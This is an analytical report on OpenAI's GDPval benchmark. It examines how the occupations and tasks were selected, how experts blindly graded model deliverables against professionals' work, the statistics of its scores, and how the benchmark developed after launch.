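# OpenAI's case for GDPval as a measure of AI's economic capability

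## What GDPval is and what OpenAI argued

GDPval is a test of how well AI models do the work of professional and office occupations. OpenAI released it on 25 September 2025 with a research paper and an announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). It is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, because OpenAI drew the tasks from occupations in the sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The test covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, including lawyers, registered nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and concierges. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and accompanying files for 220 of these, five per occupation. The scores it reported at launch are based on this smaller set, called the gold subset.

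A task consists of a request and a deliverable, which is the finished work requested, such as a document, a spreadsheet, a slide deck or sometimes a video. About two-thirds of the tasks also include at least one reference file. An experienced professional writes the task based on their own work and produces a deliverable for it. An AI model then receives the same request and files and produces its own. Graders, who are other professionals from the same occupation, rank the deliverables without knowing who or what made them. The headline figure at launch was wins plus ties, the share of comparisons in which a grader judged the model's deliverable as good as or better than the human's. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%.

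### One task, from request to deliverable

OpenAI printed one task at length in the announcement, written for a manufacturing engineer on a vehicle assembly line in June 2025. The line builds trucks that lay cable in underground mines. As the last step before a truck leaves the line, workers test it by winding a large spool of cable onto it and back off again, twice. The test takes two people. One positions the spool and has to keep turning it by hand while the cable runs off, and the other connects the loose end and starts the machine. The procedure is awkward and somewhat dangerous, and it clutters the work area. The engineer's manager wants a jig (a device that holds the work in place) so that one person can run the test alone.

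The request comes with one reference file, a PDF that gives the size of the cable drum, the information needed for the design and the structure that the answer should follow. The engineer must design the jig in 3D modelling software, build a presentation around snapshots of the design, and submit it as a single PDF. The request is for a preliminary concept only. It leaves stress, strength and cost-benefit calculations to separate tasks and excludes the 3D file from the submission. OpenAI showed the professional's own deliverable beside the request. It includes an exploded view of the cable reel design, with the parts drawn apart to show how they fit together.

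Before the task begins, somebody has noticed the problem, decided to solve it with a jig and specified the format of the answer. The remaining work is still real engineering design.

Other tasks require less invention. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), the OpenAI team behind GDPval, used one such task to illustrate grading on their poster for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard procedure for booking accommodation for incoming members who are still buying or building a house there. One reference file lists the steps and another contains the screenshots. The concierge must turn them into a clear, branded PDF that works in print and on screen. The poster shows the human's document next to one by OpenAI's GPT-5, and the grader picks the better one and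 writes down why.

### Why OpenAI wanted a direct test of capability

Researchers usually gauge AI's economic effect by how many people and firms have adopted it, what they use it for, and how much GDP growth is attributable to it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) call these lagging indicators, measures that move only after the change has happened. They note that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to get from invention to general use, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. They cite a 1987 book review in which the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In its GDPval announcement, OpenAI made the same point about the internet and smartphones, which took more than a decade to spread.

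If AI follows that pattern, a given year's economic statistics are a poor guide to what that year's models can do. A capability test gives results immediately. Its score can also be attributed to a single model, whereas a rise in GDP has many causes. So Patwardhan and colleagues propose measuring the models directly to "assess economic relevance ahead of widespread adoption". In effect, they offer GDPval as a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the economy does. But they word the claim carefully, using "relevance", which is weaker than impact, and elsewhere writing of "potential" impacts.

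The lagging indicators have so far behaved much as the argument implies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Its effects on the labor market looked small and mixed, and its effects on productivity looked small. These findings fit two explanations. The capability may have arrived before the economy has caught up, as with electricity, or something GDPval doesn't measure may be holding the economy back. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) lean toward the second explanation, arguing that tests of a single AI miss the thresholds of coordination between agents at which economic change begins. OpenAI conceded part of this in *The state of enterprise AI*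 (2025), where it wrote that significant economic value appears after firms have turned capabilities into uses at scale.

If GDPval is a leading indicator, gains on it should be followed by changes that can be observed elsewhere, and in December 2026 OpenAI's economic research group looked for such a link. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examines how business customers use the company's most capable models. For 19 kinds of department, it compares how much a new model, GPT-5.6, had improved on GDPval with how fast the share of requests going to the most capable models had grown. Larger gains went with faster growth, with a correlation of 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). That accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments, and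 with 19 data points chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, roughly 15% of the time. The study is the right kind of test for OpenAI's argument, but it supports the argument only weakly. Mokski and Sarkar themselves conclude only that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but do not capture everything that drives it. Greater usage also does not establish greater output, since a department can send more requests without producing more.

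### From exam questions to pieces of work

OpenAI presented GDPval as the next step in a line of increasingly realistic tests. The first was MMLU, a set of exam-style questions across dozens of subjects. SWE-Bench then tested fixing software bugs, and MLE-Bench tested training and analysing machine-learning models. SWE-Lancer used freelance software jobs and the sums clients had paid for them. GDPval widened the range to 44 occupations, including nurses, estate agents and police supervisors as well as software developers. Tejal Patwardhan, GDPval's lead researcher, told Axios in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) that OpenAI could at last measure performance "in the real world — not just on academic tests", and called this a key way to track progress towards artificial general intelligence. OpenAI has since extended the approach beyond the workplace with *LifeVal*,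 which tests how well AI helps with everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork.

The move towards realism also has drawbacks. Exam answers can be checked against a key and bug fixes can be tested, but nobody can write a key for the design of a cable jig, so GDPval relies on graders' judgement. It also lacks the market prices that SWE-Lancer had. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the dollar value of a task by multiplying the hours its writer says it takes by the median wage in the occupation. This is a reasonable estimate of what the work costs, but not necessarily of what a customer would pay for the result.

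OpenAI claims six advantages for GDPval over earlier tests. The first is realism. The tasks are based on actual work products, go through several rounds of expert review and include estimates of time and cost. The second is breadth. GDPval covers 44 occupations, while SWE-Lancer covers one, and OpenAI matched the tasks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks each involves. Starting from work in general is useful because records of AI use can only show where people already use AI. The third is the variety of file formats, which include design files, audio and slide decks, with as many as 38 reference files for a single task. The fourth is the length of the tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average and several weeks in extreme cases, although half the tasks in the full set take four hours or less.

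In *GDPx*, a rival benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to GDPval's breadth. They call it a mistake to build a general test on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models bring large returns, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Their criticism holds if the aim is to follow the frontier of AI or its early revenue. OpenAI's aim was wider, and a test that skipped government and real estate would be poorly suited to a claim about the whole economy.

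The two remaining advantages, subjectivity and the lack of an upper limit, are more debatable. Patwardhan and colleagues consider it a strength that GDPval's graders weigh structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness. Clients and managers also weigh these qualities, so a test that ignored them would miss part of what makes work good. But including them means a model can do better through attractive formatting.

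A test with an answer key reaches its upper limit once models get everything right. GDPval instead scores a model by how often its work beats a rival deliverable, so if models come to beat the professionals nearly every time, OpenAI can replace the professionals with a stronger model and keep measuring. But the score has an economic meaning because it compares models with professionals, and a win rate of one model over another would lose that meaning.

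### The case in four premises

OpenAI did not set out its case as a formal argument. Reconstructed from the paper and the announcement, it runs as follows:

1. The tasks represent economically valuable work.
2. Blind comparison by experts measures the quality of that work.
3. AI models are approaching expert quality and improving steadily.
4. The results therefore tell us something about AI's economic impact before adoption does.

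The argument depends on premises 1 and 2, because even a steadily rising score would mean little if the tasks were marginal or the graders unreliable.

Premise 3 is an empirical finding from 2025, when Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly linear improvement across successive OpenAI models. Axios quoted a stronger statement from OpenAI, that progress was "super-linear" and accelerating, which does not match the paper. "Approaching" is now too weak a word, because the top model on the ICLR poster has about 74% wins plus ties.

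Premise 4 follows from the others only with the further assumption that once a model can produce a good deliverable, firms will eventually change what they do, and that the obstacles mostly just delay this change. The history of electricity makes this assumption plausible for technologies that did eventually transform the economy, but it doesn't help predict which capabilities will do so.

### What OpenAI did not claim

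OpenAI did not claim in any of the four premises that AI will replace the people in these 44 occupations. Its announcement said that most jobs are "more than just a collection of tasks that can be written ...". It expected models to take over routine, well-specified tasks and leave people more time for creative work and judgement. It also acknowledged that GDPval tasks are one-shot. The model gets full instructions and answers once, whereas a lawyer may first have to talk to the client to find out whether a legal brief is the right document to write.

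Ronnie Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, told Axios that the direct effect on the job market would be hard to track and that he saw the economic value in AI "as a complement to workers". GDPval cannot confirm this forecast because it compares a model's work with a person's but doesn't show whether an employer would use the model to assist the person or replace them.

The published claims also became narrower over time. The 2025 abstract described "real-world economically valuable tasks". When the paper appeared at ICLR in 2026, the abstract of the full conference text, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval*, referred to "digital knowledge-work tasks", while the abstract in the official proceedings, from Patwardhan and colleagues, referred to "knowledge-work tasks". The title remained as broad as before. The conference text also corrected the 2025 description of 47.6% of the tasks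 from "just over half" to "just under half".

In an ethics statement in the conference text, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that others could misuse the results "to make premature claims about job replacement" or to single out particular roles for automation. They state that the findings should not inform decisions about hiring, firing, promotion or pay. They say they therefore stress limitations such as the difference between capability and adoption.

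## How the occupations and tasks were chosen, and how much work they represent

Premise 1, that GDPval's tasks represent economically valuable work, depends on how the occupations and tasks were chosen. OpenAI chose the occupations by applying a fixed rule to government statistics. Professionals in those occupations then chose the tasks, with far more discretion.

### From nine sectors to 44 occupations

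Patwardhan and colleagues began with every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine qualified, from real estate at 13.8% to information (publishing, film, broadcasting and similar businesses) at 5.4%. Together they account for about 76% of GDP. Construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants fell below the 5% threshold. The budget was too small to collect tasks from every industry, or from more than five occupations in each.

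Within each sector, OpenAI ranked occupations by the total wages of everyone in them and kept the top five that counted as predominantly digital. To decide which counted, it had GPT-4o, one of its models from 2024, classify each task that O*NET lists for an occupation as either manual or physical work, or digital or knowledge work. It based each task's weight on the average of the task's O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance. An occupation's digital score was the percentage of its total task weight that came from digital or knowledge tasks. Occupations needed a score of at least 60%, a threshold that OpenAI described as a starting point for the first version.

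Lawyers and software developers score 100%, registered nurses 81% and recreation workers 62.5%. Counter and rental clerks, who rent out things like cars and tools, score 63.9%, because GPT-4o labelled ten of their 16 tasks digital. If it had labelled any one of those ten differently, the occupation would have been excluded. The labels look a little arbitrary. GPT-4o counted advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as physical. Only recreation workers and rental clerks score below 70%, so few of the 44 occupations were included because of a doubtful label, though others may have narrowly missed inclusion for the same reason.

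The team assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, which produced some odd results. Private detectives are under retail, and customer service representatives are under finance. General and operations managers work throughout the economy, but the team counted all $477 billion of their combined pay under retail. Retail has only four occupations, presumably because no fifth passed the digital test, so the total is 44 instead of 45. Schoolteachers are missing, although they are among the largest groups of public employees. The team probably assigned them to education, which is too small a sector to qualify. The five government occupations are compliance officers, administrative services managers, social workers, police supervisors and recreation workers.

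### Three trillion dollars in pay

People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025), the survey behind OpenAI's wage data, covers 154.2 million jobs with an average wage of $67,920, or about $10.5 trillion in total wages. The 44 occupations account for about 29% of that. The survey omits overtime, some bonuses and most of farming. The share is about 24% of the broader total for 2024, $12.4 trillion, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National income* series.

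That is a lot for 44 of the 831 occupations OpenAI started with, but much less than the 76% of GDP that the nine sectors produce. The uncovered work in those sectors includes most of the country's person-to-person and manual jobs. GDPval omits the three largest occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which are home health and personal care aides, retail salespersons, and fast food and counter workers. Each employs about four million people.

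The $3 trillion is the total pay of everyone in the chosen occupations, including pay for work that the test leaves out. Scaling each occupation's pay by its digital score lowers the total only slightly, to about $2.8 trillion. But the label "digital" was applied broadly, because GPT-4o had to classify every task as either digital or physical, even a conversation with a customer. Five of the rental clerk's ten digital tasks, such as explaining fees and answering the telephone, consist largely of talking to customers, and they make up half of the occupation's digital score. When OpenAI later screened tasks for the test itself, it applied a stricter standard and looked for work done primarily on a computer, so an occupation could qualify because of conversations that the test then excluded.

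GDPval also follows GDP less closely than its name suggests. OpenAI used GDP to choose the sectors, but then gave every occupation the same number of tasks. General and operations managers together earn about 265 times as much as concierges together, yet each occupation has five tasks in the gold subset. The ten occupations in real estate and information supply 23% of the tasks and earn about 3% of the pay. Real estate is a large sector mainly because the national accounts count rent as output, including a notional rent on owner-occupied homes, and little of that rent goes to wages. The headline score therefore gives each occupation equal weight. A score weighted by pay would be closer to what OpenAI wants to measure.

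### Who wrote and reviewed the tasks

OpenAI recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct approaches and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed at least four years' experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility, and they had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those accepted had 14 years' experience on average, and their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing, the US Postal Service and Budget Rent a Car. Each occupation had at least five of these experts. These requirements raise the standard a model has to meet. They may also skew the tasks towards senior work, since an order clerk with 14 years' experience and a team to manage probably does different work from most order clerks.

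OpenAI allowed the deliverable to be either work the writer had already produced on the job or a similar piece constructed for the test. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the projects in another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, more realistic because freelancers had already completed them for paying clients.

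GDPval relies on repeated review of its tasks, which went through five human reviews on average and never fewer than three. OpenAI's models first screened each submission and flagged tasks that did not fit the occupation or seemed to take only five minutes, though the task writers could ignore these flags. A generalist then checked the task against the project's rules. Next, a reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the materials supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the standard.

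Experts rated the tasks in the full set 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness on average, with a median of 5. These ratings are encouraging, but they come from inside the project. OpenAI also drew most of its reviewers from the task writers whose own tasks it judged best, so a shared idea of what makes a good task could easily go unchallenged at every stage.

### How long the tasks take and what they are worth

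A few very long tasks pull the averages up, so the medians give a better idea of a typical task.

| | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold subset, hours of expert work | 5 | 9.5 | 100 |
| Gold subset, estimated value | $175 | $398 | $4,114 |
| Full set, hours of expert work | 4 | 8.6 | 605 |
| Full set, estimated value | $147 | $391 | $32,029 |

The longest task in the full set would take one person about 15 weeks, but a quarter of the tasks in the gold subset take less than two and a half hours. A typical task takes a morning or a day and is worth less than $200 at the median wage for the occupation.

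The main text of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues gives an average of seven hours, which matches neither mean in the table. It is close to the 404 minutes they use for the gold subset when estimating time and cost savings, but they do not explain why the 404-minute figure differs from 9.5 hours. All the figures are based on the task writers' estimates, which other professionals in the occupation checked and corrected.

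### What coverage of O*NET means

According to the 2026 abstract, GDPval covers the majority of O*NET work activities for its 44 occupations. Work activities are broad categories that apply across the whole economy, such as "thinking creatively" or "analyzing data/information". There are only 41, and tasks in the gold subset involve 26 of them (63%), as well as 25 of O*NET's 35 skills.

O*NET tasks are much more specific. Those for a rental clerk include computing charges, preparing rental forms and reserving items for requested times. The 44 occupations have 1,470 such tasks, and the gold subset involves 208 of them, or 14%. Some of the missing tasks are physical, and GDPval was never meant to include those. Leaving out physical work would raise the coverage only to about 16%, because the average digital score across the 44 occupations is 89%.

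Both percentages are correct. The first shows that the test draws on many kinds of activity, and the second shows that it samples each job thinly, because it has only five tasks per occupation while O*NET lists 33 on average. A task can count as covered even if the test includes only one form of it. A single lease agreement, for example, would count as covering contract drafting. The full set has six times as many tasks and presumably covers more, but the reported scores are based on the gold subset.

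GDPval's tasks are a thin sample of what people do at work, and they were not drawn at random from a record of that work. Random selection lets a small opinion poll represent a large population. Without it, how well GDPval's tasks represent the work depends on the writers' and reviewers' sense of what is typical.

### What the test leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the test excludes manual work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, access to personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. These exclusions may remove a modest part of a film editor's or financial analyst's job, but they remove much of what employers pay sales managers, social workers and nurses to do. The nursing tasks that remain are largely paperwork, such as care plans and reports, while most of nurses' $323 billion in annual pay, the second-largest sum on the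 list, is for other work.

The tasks are also one-shot and fully specified. Brand and Burnham add that GDPval supplies only the information a task needs, whereas an office worker has to find it among many files and applications. Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, tries to reproduce that search by adding duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task.

OpenAI's graders judged 89% of the requests in the gold subset to be well specified, meaning that the instructions were as clear and detailed as they would expect in practice, and fewer than 3% to be overspecified. This is reasonable evidence that the wording doesn't give too much away, but it doesn't address the work that comes before a clear request exists.

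OpenAI tested part of this by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The scores cannot be compared directly with the published ones because OpenAI used an earlier version of the gold subset. GPT-5 was also the only model tested and is now more than a year old, so newer models may cope better. But the test was mild, because GPT-5 still received the right files and a request for a particular piece of work, and many people start on a problem with less.

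Brand and Burnham conclude that progress on GDPval will probably track AI's real usefulness, mainly as an assistant for isolated tasks. That seems right, and it supports a narrower version of premise 1. The tasks are valuable work, but they represent the part of each job that someone can write down and hand over.

### Would different tasks represent work better?

Transformer's early article *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* raised the problem that people in the same occupation do different things. A camp director and a city community centre employee are both recreation workers, but the director might regard managing activities and equipment rentals as the core of the job, while the community centre employee spends far more time scheduling facilities and doing paperwork. If each writes tasks from experience, the tasks depend on whom OpenAI happened to recruit.

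OpenAI's best reply is that it anticipated this problem by using several writers for every occupation and recruiting for variety, for example lawyers from different practice areas and firms of different sizes. A set of 30 tasks per occupation can include both the camp director and the community centre, but a set of five has less room for such variety. The reviewers' ratings also don't show whether the set is representative, because each rating covers a single task, and a set of individually typical tasks can still have the wrong proportions.

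Errors of this kind would make a statement about recreation workers alone unreliable. They should partly cancel out in a score pooled over 44 occupations, since one occupation's sample may be too hard for models and another's too easy. The effects of the exclusions above won't cancel out, because they shift every occupation's sample towards self-contained documents.

SemiAnalysis goes further and would take tasks only from the few fields where it expects early AI revenue. Its benchmark, GDPx, released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, developed with 14 specialist partners. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Kan and colleagues also call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models, because OpenAI designed its tasks before the wide use of AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. They acknowledge GDPval is still the most popular general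 benchmark in announcements of new models.

Their argument about difficulty is good, because a test on which models already beat professionals most of the time is of limited use for comparing the best models. Their argument about selection is weaker, because it depends on a forecast of where the revenue will arise, which OpenAI's rule does not require.

The two tests also sample different parts of the same professions. Both include law and finance, but Kan and colleagues deliberately made the GDPx tasks in these fields extremely challenging, and nearly every model scores zero on them. Those results show the limits of the best models but are little help in estimating how much of an ordinary lawyer's or analyst's week a model could handle. GDPval's more routine tasks are better suited to that question.

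## How experts graded the work and what the scores show

Premises 2 and 3 depend on how OpenAI ran the grading. Premise 2 is that blind comparison by experts measures quality, and premise 3 is that models are approaching expert quality.

### Nine comparisons for every task

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models on the 220 tasks of the gold subset. Four were OpenAI's (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5), and the others were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took a grader more than an hour on average.

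Graders earned at least $40 an hour, and their pay did not depend on whether the model or the human won. OpenAI occasionally offered bonuses for completing more work, subject to quality checks, which gave graders some reason to hurry.

The person whose work was compared with the models' had also written the task, and so knew exactly what was wanted, an advantage another professional would not have had. This made it a demanding comparison for the models, but the human answer came from only one person, and nobody measured how a second professional would have done against it.

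### The launch scores and the meaning of parity

Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, followed by GPT-5 at 38.8% and o3 at 34.1%, both at high reasoning settings, then o4-mini at about 29% and GPT-4o at about 12.5%. Some launch-day coverage gave higher figures, 49% for Claude and 40.6% for GPT-5. A TechCrunch report, reprinted as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans*, gave GPT-4o 13.7%. These higher figures probably came from an earlier count, since Axios already reported 47.6% for Claude.

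A model that is exactly as good as the professionals will score above 50% on wins plus ties if any comparisons end in a tie, because the measure counts each tie as a full win for the model. If a share *t* of comparisons are ties and each side wins half of the rest, the model scores (1 − *t*)/2 + *t*, which equals (1 + *t*)/2. OpenAI has drawn its human baseline at 50%, which represents parity only if there are no ties.

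The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro* reports wins and ties separately for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. GPT-5.4 won 70.8% of comparisons, tied 12.2% and lost 17.0%, so it won or tied 83.0%. With that many ties, a model at parity, winning as often as it loses, would win or tie 56.1%, and GPT-5.4 is far above that. If Claude Opus 4.1 had tied equally often in 2025, it would have won about 35% of its comparisons and lost 52%. That would have put it more than eight points short of parity, rather than just over two points short of 50%. "Approaching" parity was a fair but generous description at the time.

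Epoch AI charts only wins by default. This errs in the other direction, because a model as good as the experts would score below 50% if there were any ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give such a model 50%, however many ties there were.

### Where the models won and lost

Claude did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. Patwardhan and colleagues first described GPT-5's strength as accuracy, including correct calculations, but changed this to following instructions in the corrected paper. The faults that graders described give only limited support to either contrast with Claude. The table adds up the paper's finer categories.

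| Share of samples with each fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing or wrong content or format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

By this count, Claude followed instructions slightly better than GPT-5, with a large gap between those two and the other models. The labels account for only a minority of the losses. They cover 15% of Claude's samples and 18% of GPT-5's, but the two models lost 52% and 61% of their comparisons. In the remaining losses, the grader may simply have preferred the human's version, or given reasons too vague to classify.

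The low rate of factual errors deserves some suspicion. Graders can spot a broken slide at a glance, but they may need more than the hour or two they spent grading to find a wrong assumption deep in a spreadsheet.

Scores also varied by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude scored 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations, and GPT-5 scored 36% on Excel files. Both did worse on plain text. The Decoder suspects that neat layout swayed the graders even where the content was no better. That is possible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so they may have been harder for the models.

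An experiment with GPT-5 gives more direct evidence. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The team wrote a prompt telling the model to turn each page into an image and inspect it before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also asked for checks on correctness, and the team had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts, so the gain can't be attributed to formatting alone. Clients would object to black squares too, but a hurried grader may judge the content by its appearance.

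Raising the reasoning effort setting helped by a similar amount, adding up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3. Every model's win rate was highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

### How bad the losses were

A losing deliverable can be anything from slightly duller than the winner to dangerously wrong, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. The catastrophic category covers things like giving a wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud or insulting a customer.

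GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so these ratings imply that roughly 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and nearly 2% were catastrophic. A win rate doesn't show this, because it counts catastrophic failures and narrow losses the same way. The exercise didn't cover the professionals' losing deliverables, so there is no human rate to compare with.

In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5's version was the better one.

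### How far the graders agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same deliverable is 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|, so it is 1 when the graders choose the same side, 0 when they choose opposite sides, and 0.5 when only one declares a tie. Averaged over all pairs, inter-rater agreement was 70.8%.

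Two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, or 56% if they picked among the three verdicts at random. Chance agreement is higher when the results are lopsided. GPT-4o lost about seven comparisons in eight, so two graders who each favoured the human seven times in eight, without reading anything, would agree 78% of the time. The same calculation for the five models whose scores appear above, ignoring ties, gives an average chance level of about 59%. On that basis, the experts' agreement was only about three-tenths of the way from chance to perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that standard chance-corrected statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, apply less directly to ordered verdicts, but weighted versions exist for such verdicts.

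Any single verdict is therefore weak evidence. The average over 1,980 comparisons is much more reliable because random disagreements largely cancel out, but arbitrary verdicts still pull every score towards the middle. This would have raised the scores of the weak models of 2025, and it would understate the lead of a model that is clearly better than the professionals.

OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. Chance alone would produce 59% agreement, so the grader exceeded chance by little more than half as much as the experts did. It was also least reliable on OpenAI's own stronger models, and OpenAI excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not grade properly. OpenAI said from the start that it would not use this grader to replace experts.

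Scores based on fewer tasks are also less precise. The margin of error on a model's overall score is between two and seven points, depending on how closely the nine comparisons on each task resemble one another. For a single occupation, with five tasks, it is at least 15 points and could exceed 40. The launch results are therefore too imprecise to show whether AI is better at an editor's work or an accountant's.

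### Blinding, set-ups and OpenAI's interest

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left style and content unchanged. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. GPT-5's black squares must have been another clue for a grader who had seen them before. A grader who recognises AI work may mark it down out of distrust or be impressed by it, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Asking graders to guess which deliverable was human would have shown how often they could tell.

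The models also ran under different conditions. OpenAI ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' apps, partly to use Claude's new file-creation tools. It ran its own models through its API and gave them web search, a tool for running code and extra software libraries. This was a reasonable way to get good work from each, but the ranking therefore compares whole products as much as models.

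OpenAI wrote the test, paid the graders and ran the models, so it could have favoured its own models. But it published a result in which a competitor beat its best model by almost nine points, which is good evidence that it didn't. The result is weaker evidence that the comparison between AI and people was fair, because a company that sells AI benefits from reports that models are approaching expert quality, whichever model scores highest.

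### Scores since the launch

The 2025 scores are now a historical baseline. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* described that model as its first to perform "at or above a human expert level". Expert human judges rated it better than or equal to the human professional in 70.9% of comparisons. The claim still holds after correcting for ties, because GPT-5.2 lost only 29.1% of its comparisons and so won more than it lost unless over 41% of them were ties. OpenAI reported further gains in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

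| Model | Score reported | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |

OpenAI did not specify who graded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though it used the same measure. If experts did, the leading models now beat professionals on these tasks by a wide margin. The score rose by about 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but by less than two between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Pro versions of those last two models, which OpenAI offers for the hardest work, scored slightly below the standard ones. This suggests that the test was becoming less able to distinguish between the best models.

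OpenAI then stopped reporting the measure at its main launches. *GPT‑5.6*, published in July 2026, replaces it with a machine-graded version, and the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include neither version. OpenAI seems to have kept running GDPval internally, since its economists used GPT-5.6's gains on the test in their December study of business demand.

### The machine-graded version

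The replacement is GDPval-AA, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* describes how models work on OpenAI's public tasks with a command line and web access. AI judges then compare pairs of deliverables without knowing which model made them, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The comparisons don't include the professionals' deliverables, so the ratings show which models the judges prefer but not whether any model matches the professionals.

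In the July table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,760 points, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, with 1,748. That gap gives Claude Fable 5 about a 52% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second on its overall index, which combines GDPval-AA with other tests.

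Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA are not comparable. The first version used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 ranked first with 1,428 points, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis reset the scale in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, and adjusted it again in September. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now specifies a panel of judges and one attempt per task, whereas OpenAI made three attempts per task in 2025.

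The machine-graded results separate models much more than OpenAI's percentages do. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% against the professionals and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.3%. If each percentage is the chance of beating the same opponent, GPT-5.5 should beat Gemini about 73% of the time. Their ratings in the July table, 1,494 and 962, imply about 95%. AI judges may be more consistent than people, or they may reward qualities that experts care less about. Gemini may also have performed poorly with the tools that Artificial Analysis provides. Experts would have to grade the same pairs of deliverables to show which explanation is right.

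### Training towards the test

OpenAI published the 220 tasks in September 2025, which allowed any developer to practise on them, and it also has the 1,100 it kept private. At launch, OpenAI reported that further training had improved an experimental GPT-5's performance on GDPval, but did not say by how much. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, all typical GDPval deliverables. Human raters preferred that model's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, partly because they looked better.

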